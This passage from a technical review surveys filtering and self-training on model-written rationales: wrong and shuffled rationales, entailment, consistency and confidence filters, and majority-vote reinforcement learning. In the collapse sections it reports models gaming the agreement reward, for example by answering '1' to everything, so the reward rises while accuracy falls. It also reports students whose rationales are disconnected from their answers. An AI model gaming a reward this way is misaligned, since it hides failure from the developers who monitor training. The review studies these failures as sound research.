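Other experiments suggest that some loss of diversity does students little harm. Guha and colleagues fixed the number of examples and compared one response per question with 16 responses per question, which meant using far fewer questions. When they kept duplicate questions, using 16 responses scored 1.5 points higher in programming, about the same in science and 1.8 points lower in mathematics. Drawing programming questions from 16 sources instead of the best two lowered the average score from 41.3 to 36.4, because the extra sources were worse. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) also varied the number of distinct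 questions with the amount of data fixed, and concluded that question diversity was not the main bottleneck.

These studies varied diversity directly. They didn't measure how much diversity a quality filter removes, or whether restoring it would improve the student.

### Training on wrong rationales

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained student models on rationales they knew to be wrong. They used questions whose answers appear in a supplied passage. For each question, a program wrote a two-step rationale that named the type of question and then quoted the relevant fact. For the wrong version, the program chose an incorrect type and an irrelevant fact. Both versions ended with the correct answer.

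The table gives the accuracy of students trained on answers alone, on sound rationales and on wrong rationales. The last two columns show how often the students' own rationales named the right type of question.

| Questions and student | Answers alone | Sound rationales | Wrong rationales | Type right, trained on sound | Type right, trained on wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% | 47.1% | 20.4% |
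| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% | 39.1% | 18.8% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 60.0% | 21.6% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% | 60.4% | 6.9% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% | 59.9% | 20.0% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 60.6% | 17.8% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% | 61.7% | 3.5% |

Students trained on sound rationales answered more accurately than those trained on wrong ones in four of the seven cases, and less accurately in the other three. The effect on their reasoning was much clearer, with students trained on sound rationales naming the right type of question at least twice as often as the others in every case.

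In one CoTemp question, the student has to find where a man was working while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A Llama student trained on wrong rationales cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 in its rationale, then answered correctly. It had learned to produce the rationale and the answer more or less separately.

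This separation is easier to learn here than in many other tasks because the student can find the answer in the passage without any written reasoning. Training on answers alone gave the best result in three of the seven cases. The training answers were also always correct, so this experiment doesn't test the effect of wrong answers, which often accompany the bad rationales that a filter without ground truth accepts.

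Two other studies did train on rationales with wrong answers. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), a stronger model wrote rationales for the training questions, and student models trained on those with incorrect final answers could outperform students trained on correct solutions written by people. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* compared correct and incorrect model-written rationales and found that neither correctness nor question diversity was the main bottleneck when a student learns long reasoning from another model.

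Parts of a rationale can be useful even when its answer is wrong. The miscounted fence rationale, for example, converts a furlong to yards and divides correctly before making its one mistake. But *Shape of Thought* compared a model's wrong rationales with human solutions, so the writer differed as well as the correctness, and the comparison doesn't show that a model's wrong rationales are as good as its right ones.

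### Shuffled rationales

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, had Mistral-7B write rationales for commonsense questions and trained three small models on them. They placed the rationale either before or after the answer, and in some runs they removed its coherence by shuffling its tokens into a random order.

On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 scored 63.1% when trained on answers alone and 67.2% with the rationale before the answer. Shuffling that rationale cut the score to 34.6%. With the rationale after the answer, the score was 70.9%, and shuffling only lowered it to 69.6%. The other two student models showed the same pattern. Phi-1.5 fell from 70.8% to 19.4% when the shuffled rationale came first, about the score from guessing among five options.

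The order matters because a model writes from left to right. If the answer comes first, the student writes it before any reasoning, and the rationale serves only as extra information during training. A few key words were enough to provide that information. Wadhwa and colleagues estimated which tokens in the rationale most influenced the answer, and training GPT-2 on those alone, placed after the answer, gave 71.3%. If the rationale comes first, the student has to continue from it to the answer, and a student trained on shuffled text continues from scrambled words.

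The finding that coherence doesn't matter therefore applies only when the rationale follows the answer, whereas reasoning models write the rationale first. The wrong rationales used by Bhambri and colleagues also came before the answer, but they were well formed and followed a fixed pattern, so a student model could learn to write them and then ignore them when answering.

### Better answers and better rationales

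A filter can improve a student's answers without improving its rationales, and the reverse is also possible. The OpenThoughts comparison measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether skipping the filter made the students' reasoning less reliable. Jiang, Peng and colleagues found more false steps in their medical student model's rationales, although its answers improved. Correct answers in the training data don't guarantee an accurate student either. Lee and colleagues lowered accuracy by training on correct rationales from a model that had been shown the answer before writing them.

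How easily people can follow a rationale is a poor guide to how well it trains a student. Bhambri and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1's rationales with summaries and explanations of them, and with their own program-written rationales. Training on the original R1 text gave the most accurate answers for every student except Qwen3-8B. Yet when 100 people each rated one type, they found R1's rationales the hardest to follow (3.46 out of 5 for ease) and the program-written ones the easiest (4.84). A judge that rewards clear explanations could therefore reject the text that would most improve a student's answers.

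### ZARA: does the rationale support the answer?

In *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) filter rationales by textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text supports or contradicts another. They first train a small model on 48 labelled examples with rationales. The model then writes answers and rationales for unlabelled questions. The researchers rewrite each result as a premise and a conclusion, and three existing entailment models score how well the premise supports the conclusion. They add the highest-scoring results to the training set and train the original model again.

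In one task, the model has to pick the sentence that makes less sense. It picks "I drove my computer to the gas station" and explains that you can't drive a computer. Since the explanation contradicts the sentence, the filter accepts it as a good reason for calling the sentence nonsensical.

The arrows show accuracy before and after the added training.

| Task | 200 million parameters | 770 million | 2.7 billion |
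|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical sentences | 67.3% → 74.1% | 81.3% → 87.2% | 89.0% → 93.7% |
| Offensive posts | 67.5% → 72.9% | 71.1% → 74.7% | 71.7% → 76.1% |
| Entailment | 75.0% → 78.0% | 84.8% → 86.0% | 87.4% → 89.5% |
| Commonsense questions | 41.4% → 39.5% | 57.2% → 57.6% | 65.9% → 70.0% |

Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 cases. However, the baseline was a model with no self-training, so the gains combine the effect of the extra data with that of the filter. Chen and colleagues found that their selected answers were correct more often than randomly selected ones, but they did not train a student on the random selection.

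The method assumes that convincing rationales are more likely to have correct answers, and how far this holds depends on the task. On commonsense questions, 77% of the rationales that people judged convincing had correct answers, compared with 48% of the unconvincing ones. On the entailment task, the figures were 94% and 89%, so judging whether a rationale was convincing did little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

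One of the convincing failures concerns a man who misses a flight because he stayed too long in an object made for people to relax in. The expected answer is "bed", but the model answered "couch" and explained that a couch is an object made for people to relax in. An entailment filter tests whether the rationale supports the answer, and this rationale does. The filter would probably also accept the miscounted fence rationale, because 11 posts follows from one post for every 20 yards.

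### CREST: follow-up questions

*Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) tests whether a rationale contains enough information to judge every option in a multiple-choice question. Its method, CREST, draws 16 rationales per question and first removes those that lead to a wrong answer. It then gives the model each remaining rationale and asks, one option at a time, whether that option is correct. A rationale passes if the number of wrong replies is within a limit set by the developer.

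Both steps use the known answer. A developer without that answer could check only whether the replies agree with one another, and a rationale that argues clearly for the wrong option would pass this check.

The researchers also trained a student with the first step alone, so the effect of the follow-up questions can be measured separately. Adding these questions raised accuracy in all six combinations of two models and three datasets, by between 0.5 and 1.7 points. The largest gain was for Llama 3 8B on ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, where accuracy rose from 64.4% to 66.1%. The filtered datasets were smaller, so extra data can't explain the improvement.

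Allowing some mistakes worked better than allowing none. With t = 0, which allowed no mistakes, the filter kept 42% of the rationales for CommonsenseQA and 74% for ARC. Students trained on these rationales did better than those trained without the follow-up filter, but the best results on both datasets came with t = 2. For this method, the benefit of removing weak rationales outweighed any loss of variety, but only up to a point.

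The follow-up filter also improved ratings of the rationales themselves. GPT-4o rated 100 of each student's ReClor rationales on a five-point scale, and with the filter the average rose from 2.66 to 2.92 for logical robustness and from 3.17 to 3.28 for correctness. Training the model further to prefer rationales that did better on either kind of question raised ReClor accuracy to 69.5%. A model trained directly on the correct answers, with no rationales, still scored higher, at 77.4%.

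### CORE-PO: confidence in the reasoning

CORE-PO needs only the questions. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* because majority voting ignores how a sample reached its answer. They give the example of a multiple-choice question about the temperature at which water molecules form a rigid lattice. One rationale reaches the correct answer, 0°C, by claiming that the other three options, including 32°C, are boiling points. Majority voting would reward this rationale, and the student might learn that water boils at 32°C.

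For each question, the model writes five rationales with answers. It then has to say whether each rationale is correct, and the probability it gives to "true" serves as its confidence in the reasoning, C(r | x), where x is the question and r the rationale. The model rates the answer a in the same way, and the total score is

C(r, a | x) = C(r | x) × C(a | x, r).

CORE-PO training raises the probability of the higher-scoring sample in a pair relative to the lower-scoring one. The method therefore ranks samples and has no fixed threshold for accepting them.

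The table compares it with similar training that ranks samples by majority vote. The models gave a single answer to each test question.

| Model and training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | GPQA | Hardest MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 84.2% | 84.5% | 32.4% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, majority vote | 85.7% | 86.0% | 33.7% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CORE-PO | 86.8% | 87.5% | 35.5% | 24.6% |
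| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 90.0% | 89.1% | 30.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, majority vote | 91.0% | 91.0% | 34.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CORE-PO | 91.3% | 92.2% | 37.5% | 49.6% |

CORE-PO did better than voting in six of the eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. It gained most on the multiple-choice science questions and nothing on the hardest mathematics problems. One possible reason is that a wrong rationale reaches the right option by luck more often when there are few options, so checking the reasoning improves more on voting.

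Jang and colleagues report fewer reasoning errors and more accurate answers. Before training, they had o4-mini check rationales on GPQA, and those with high confidence in the reasoning contained fewer errors than those with only a popular answer. But a model that consistently allots one post to every 20 yards would probably still give the miscounted solution a high score. The same model also scores new samples as training changes it, so its misjudgements can influence later rounds.

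## Repeated training on rationales the model selects itself

When a developer filters a model's rationales and trains the same model on them, errors that pass the filter can become more common in the rationales it writes next. If the filter is a majority vote, those errors then get more votes. Most research on this feedback uses mathematics problems, and the results depend heavily on how often the developer repeats the vote.

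### One round or many

In one round of filtering and fine-tuning, a fixed model generates all the candidates, and their majority answers become the labels before training begins. These labels stay the same even though the student may train on the data several times. Online reinforcement learning alternates between voting and training. The model answers a small batch of questions several times each, receives a reward for every response that agrees with the majority, and is updated slightly before it answers the next batch. A run can last more than a thousand steps, and the majority at each step comes from the current model's responses. Training also makes responses with below-average rewards less probable, so when the majority is wrong, the model can stop producing a correct minority answer.

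In 2022, Huang and colleagues tested a single round of their voting filter on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. The model wrote 32 rationales for each question and trained on those that passed the filter. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 73.5% when the model gave one answer, and from 74.4% to 82.1% when it voted over several answers. Accuracy with voting also rose from 90.0% to 94.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and from 63.4% to 67.9% on the hardest part of ANLI, which asks whether one text supports or contradicts another. Training on six datasets together also improved performance on six others.

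The filter worked partly because answers with more votes were more often correct on GSM8K. It kept every rationale for the winning answer, so an answer that won with 10 of 32 votes contributed a third as many training examples as one that won with 30.

These gains are now mainly of historical interest, since current models get nearly all of GSM8K right. But the experiment also showed a side effect that matters when training is repeated. The best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, rose from 0.7 before training to 1.2 afterwards. Huang and colleagues think this is because training had made the output less varied.

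### Collapse to a single answer

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same signal in online reinforcement learning. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 16 problems 32 times each. The researchers compared this with training on true answers, using three sets of problems for training and others for testing.

At first, training with voting produced gains similar to training with true answers. At its peak, voting roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On two of the training sets, this peak was about as high as with true answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, voting reached about 75% of the final performance with true answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. At 16 problems per step, the peak came about halfway through the first pass over the data, so accuracy began to fall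 before the model had seen any problem twice. On the easier MATH problems, the collapse came only after more than two passes.

After the collapse, the model wrote essentially random text followed by a template answer that was almost the same for every problem. Answering this way maximizes the reward. A model that gives its most common answer in 60% of its attempts at a question earns an average reward of 0.6, while a model that answers "1" to every question earns an average of 1 because all its attempts agree.

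*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) recorded this outcome with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Over the last 50 steps, nearly all the model's answers were "1", which was correct for about 2.4% of the problems. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% during training, while the average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00. A developer who could see only the reward would have thought training was going well.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to stop training early, using true answers for 1% of the DAPO problems to find when accuracy peaked. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so a small labelled sample was enough to choose the stopping point.

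Another approach was to set the labels by the original model's votes and keep them fixed. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to training with fresh votes. The model can't make fixed labels easier to match by giving the same answer to everything.

The last remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse through three passes over the data, and the model performed about as well as one trained on the whole set with true answers. The method doesn't need true answers, because choosing problems by the size of the majority among the model's own answers worked. But it leaves out the hard problems, which are often the ones a developer most wants the model to learn.

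### What sets the timing

He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the collapse. They used online reinforcement learning with five rewards that need no answers: majority voting and four measures of the model's confidence. With all five, performance rose and then fell, but the failures looked different:

- Majority voting and self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from uniform, declined gradually.
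- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra token lowers that probability.
- Two rewards based on average confidence per token led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

The last failure resembles what Pathak and colleagues found when they selected rationales by confidence. Many of the top-rated rationales ended in repetition.

The researchers then varied the settings for majority voting. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses per question and within 220 with 16, but training stayed stable for a full pass over the data with eight or fewer. More votes make the majority answer less random, but they can also make the model settle on it faster. A penalty for moving away from the original model delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000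 steps, or four passes over the data.

He and colleagues conclude that the model's prior, meaning how well its initial confidence matches correctness, determines when the collapse happens, and that engineering choices do not. Their results support a weaker claim, because settings clearly matter too. One poor choice, updating the model after every question in a batch, brought the collapse forward to within 20 steps. But the order in which different models collapsed stayed roughly the same when the researchers changed the settings.

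Under identical settings, seven models collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer tended to gain more from training with true answers. The researchers therefore propose using the collapse step to choose a model for reinforcement learning, since measuring it takes little compute. They say it requires no ground truth, but they define it as the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those that true answers would give. A developer without answers would need a substitute, such as the step at which nearly all responses agree.

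Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable for longer than the four-billion-parameter version, and a three-billion-parameter Llama-based model remained stable about 40 steps longer than its eight-billion-parameter counterpart. The researchers suggest that larger models fit the errors in the rewards more readily.

### Why small datasets escaped

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of different problems in the training set. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

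Shafayat and colleagues suggest a reason. The model learns from differences in reward between its responses to the same question. Once all its responses agree, they get the same reward and that question no longer changes the model. With 32 problems, the model soon reaches this point on all of them. With a large dataset, it keeps getting new questions on which more agreement earns more reward, and giving one answer to everything eventually becomes the easiest way to agree.

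He and colleagues add that training on a small set changes the model less overall. With 32 problems, the trained model's output moved about half as far from the original model's as it did with 512. A factor of two seems too small to explain by itself why one run collapses and the other does not.

In a more extreme test, they chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, every pseudo-label was wrong, but the model still improved on two other problem sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. This fits the argument by Wilson and colleagues that a wrong vote on one question need not harm the answers to others. Some of the gain may also have come from learning to format answers, since even a wrong label rewards responses with an answer that software can extract. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes early gains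 to learning the output format.

Training on a small dataset can still lower accuracy, however. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. The model's answers became nearly unanimous, and its accuracy fell to zero. In test-time training, a model usually trains on the same problems it will be tested on, so learning wrong answers lowers the score directly. He and colleagues instead measured the effect on other problems.

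Test-time training can also work well. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. A majority vote over 1,024 samples from the original model was right 50.8% of the time, while single answers from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. Voting therefore did more than make the model repeat its original majority answers, which is all the sharpening theorem would allow. The difference amounts to only about five problems, though.

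### How a wrong consensus becomes undetectable

A wrong majority vote does less harm while the other answers still vary. Suppose a model attempts a question ten times, gives the wrong answer 13 three times, and gives seven other wrong answers once each. Although 13 wins the vote, only three of the ten rewards are mistaken, because the other seven responses are also wrong and correctly receive no reward. If training raises the share of 13 to nine in ten, nine of the ten rewards are mistaken, even though 13 was already the winning answer.

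Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, call this process the consensus trap. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base online with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of correct labels stayed at about 70%.

The loss of variety also makes doubtful answers harder to spot. An answer that wins three votes in ten at first looks doubtful, but if its share rises to nine in ten with further training, it looks reliable. Pan and colleagues tried discarding questions on which the winning answer had less than 10% or 20% of the votes. This improved the labels at first, but the benefit faded as the model's answers became more uniform.

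CoVerRL also has the model that wrote the rationales check the reasoning in up to eight of those that reached the majority answer. The question stays in the training data only if more than half of the verdicts are favourable. The model learns to verify from rationales for the majority answer, which are labelled correct, and rationales for the least common answer, which are labelled incorrect. It also learns to revise solutions it has rejected.

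The table gives the average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Untrained | Majority voting | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

The paper's main gains over majority voting, 4.7 to 5.9 points, were measured with both models allowed to check and revise their answers. On first attempts, the gains were 2.7 to 3.8 points.

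During training, the share of wrong solutions that the Qwen3 verifier caught rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected about 5% of correct ones. Its approval therefore multiplied the odds that a solution was correct by about 1.2 at the start and 1.9 at the end, when the verifier still passed about half of the wrong solutions.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from learning to verify rather than from the filter. The Qwen3 model averaged 33.5% after revision with the filter but no verifier training, about the same as with voting alone. It averaged 36.8% when the verifier was trained and the filter was removed.

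The verifier's labels come from the same votes it is supposed to check. If most samples miscount the fence posts, training teaches the verifier to approve that mistake. It can improve only if the majority is right often enough on other questions to teach it to recognize sound reasoning. Using equal numbers of positive and negative examples may matter too. In a related method without this balance, the verifier learned to reject everything and accuracy fell to nearly zero, though that method also used a different training algorithm. Pan and colleagues trained for only two passes over the data, so it is unclear whether CoVerRL prevents collapse or postpones it.

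Self-checking works better when a solution is easy to verify. He and colleagues trained models on 4,000 puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. A reader can check such a solution by calculating the result, whereas checking the number of fence posts means solving the problem again. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200 but then recovered, and accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Even on these puzzles, a base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts.

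### Votes from other models

Another way to break the loop is to take the votes from models that did not write the rationales. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested this in one round of filtering and fine-tuning. The student wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems, and Liu kept up to two per problem that matched a target answer. The target was the student's own majority answer, the consensus of three other models, or the true answer.

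The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the untrained student.

| Student and test | Own majority | Panel of three models | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH-500 | +1.5 | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | −2.3 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GPQA | −0.7 | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | +9.0 | +8.5 | +10.5 |
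| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +3.7 | +5.7 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | +3.3 | +2.7 | +2.7 |

For the smaller student, the panel recovered most of the gain from true answers on MATH-500. Liu attributes this to the panel not sharing the student's systematic errors. But two of the three panel models were mathematics specialists with seven billion parameters, so they may also have been more accurate than the student, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of independence from that of accuracy.

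The larger student gained about as much from its own votes as from the panel's. Liu suggests that the student's samples were already reliable enough. According to the paper's text, the panel matched or beat self-agreement on all three tests at this size, but the table shows the panel slightly behind on two.

Liu trained each student only once per target, so small differences are weak evidence. On GSM8K, the larger student gained less from true answers than from either kind of vote, which suggests that runs can differ by several points by chance. The panel's 3-point advantage for the smaller student amounts to 15 problems on MATH-500.

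### How often models share a wrong answer

Outside votes help only if the other models make different mistakes. Liu measured the correlation between errors on a scale from 0 (one model's failure on a question gives no information about another's) to 1 (they always fail together). The average was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different Qwen models, and 0.47 for models from different families, so most of the correlation remained even across families.

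Failing on the same question is less harmful to a vote than giving the same wrong answer. Liu's formula combines the two. For M models, the chance that all of them agree on one wrong answer is

sᴹ × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1,

where a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation of their errors, and s is the chance that a model that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer. The product is the chance that every model is wrong. For four models that are each right 70% of the time, it would be 0.8% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.47, it is about 11%. If s is 0.8, all four then agree on the same wrong answer on nearly 5% of questions.

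Assuming a single tempting answer is too simple for some tests, so Liu also used a version that allows several. This version predicted the accuracy of the panel's consensus to within 2.8 points on average over seven benchmarks. A developer needs a labelled sample to measure a, ρ and s before using either version.

Liu also measured how often four models from different families agreed unanimously and how often they were then right.

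| Test | Questions with unanimous answers | Unanimous answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| GPQA (science) | 13.1% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 48.0% | 70.2% |

Unanimity worked very well as a filter on MATH-500 but much less well on science and general knowledge. On GPQA, the panel was unanimously wrong on six questions. Two were grading mistakes, and the other four came from shared assumptions. In one, every model gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. The panel's overall accuracy on GPQA was only 36.9%, which is low for models of this strength, so the test's set-up may have caused some of the errors.

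Other studies also find that different models often make the same mistakes:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.
- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions that both missed. Chance would give about 31%. The sample is small, but both models were usually confident in these shared errors.
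- In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), three leading models from different companies judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different companies had errors about as correlated as judges from the same company.
- *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about images and estimated that they were worth fewer than three independent voters.

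The effect of choosing a model from a different developer varies between studies. *Hidden Clones* found a correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 across them, a wider gap than Liu measured. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models agree more on wrong answers when they share a developer or architecture, and when they are more accurate. Outside votes may therefore become less independent as models improve.

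Only some of these figures measure shared misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But when an unlikely event happens, all reasonable forecasts miss in the same direction. Difficult questions similarly raise correlations in other tests, even if the models fail for different reasons. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure more relevant to voting. Among all pairs of answers with at least one mistake, it counts how often both models gave the same wrong answer.

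### Hidden answer keys and Qwen models

Nearly all the training experiments use mathematics problems with known answers, which the researchers hide from the model but use to measure accuracy. Without known answers, a developer could not see accuracy falling while the reward rises. Early stopping, the simplest remedy, therefore requires some known answers, though 1% of DAPO is only about 170 problems.

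A few true answers can also help during training. *When Self-Belief Misleads* identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of collapse and replaces some of them with true ones. Replacing the labels whose correction would change the training signal most prevented collapse, but the model still collapsed with the other selection methods tested.

Voting also suits mathematics because software can compare the answers and mistakes tend to scatter across many possible wrong ones. Where a question has only a few plausible answers or invites a common misconception, mistakes concentrate on one wrong answer, as in the legal and science tests. Huang and colleagues did find gains on commonsense and language tasks, but after only one round. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) review the wider field in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* and warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable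 to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

The choice of models is another limit. Shafayat and colleagues used one Qwen model, and both student models in Liu's study were Qwen models. He and colleagues found that a Llama base model collapsed by step 40, while one Qwen-based model, already trained on DeepSeek-R1's rationales, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. They also mention concerns that some models may have seen benchmark problems before. If a model has memorised the answers, voting will recover them and look more effective than it would on new questions.

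The main comparisons score final answers, so they don't show whether the rationales became sounder. Huang and colleagues stopped after one round, as did Liu, while the collapses occurred in online reinforcement learning with hundreds of updates. Filtering a large batch, fine-tuning on it, and repeating this five or ten times falls between the two. The labels stay fixed within each round, which should slow the feedback, but each new model's rationales are still selected by its own votes. None of these experiments measured how many such rounds a model can complete before its accuracy starts to fall.
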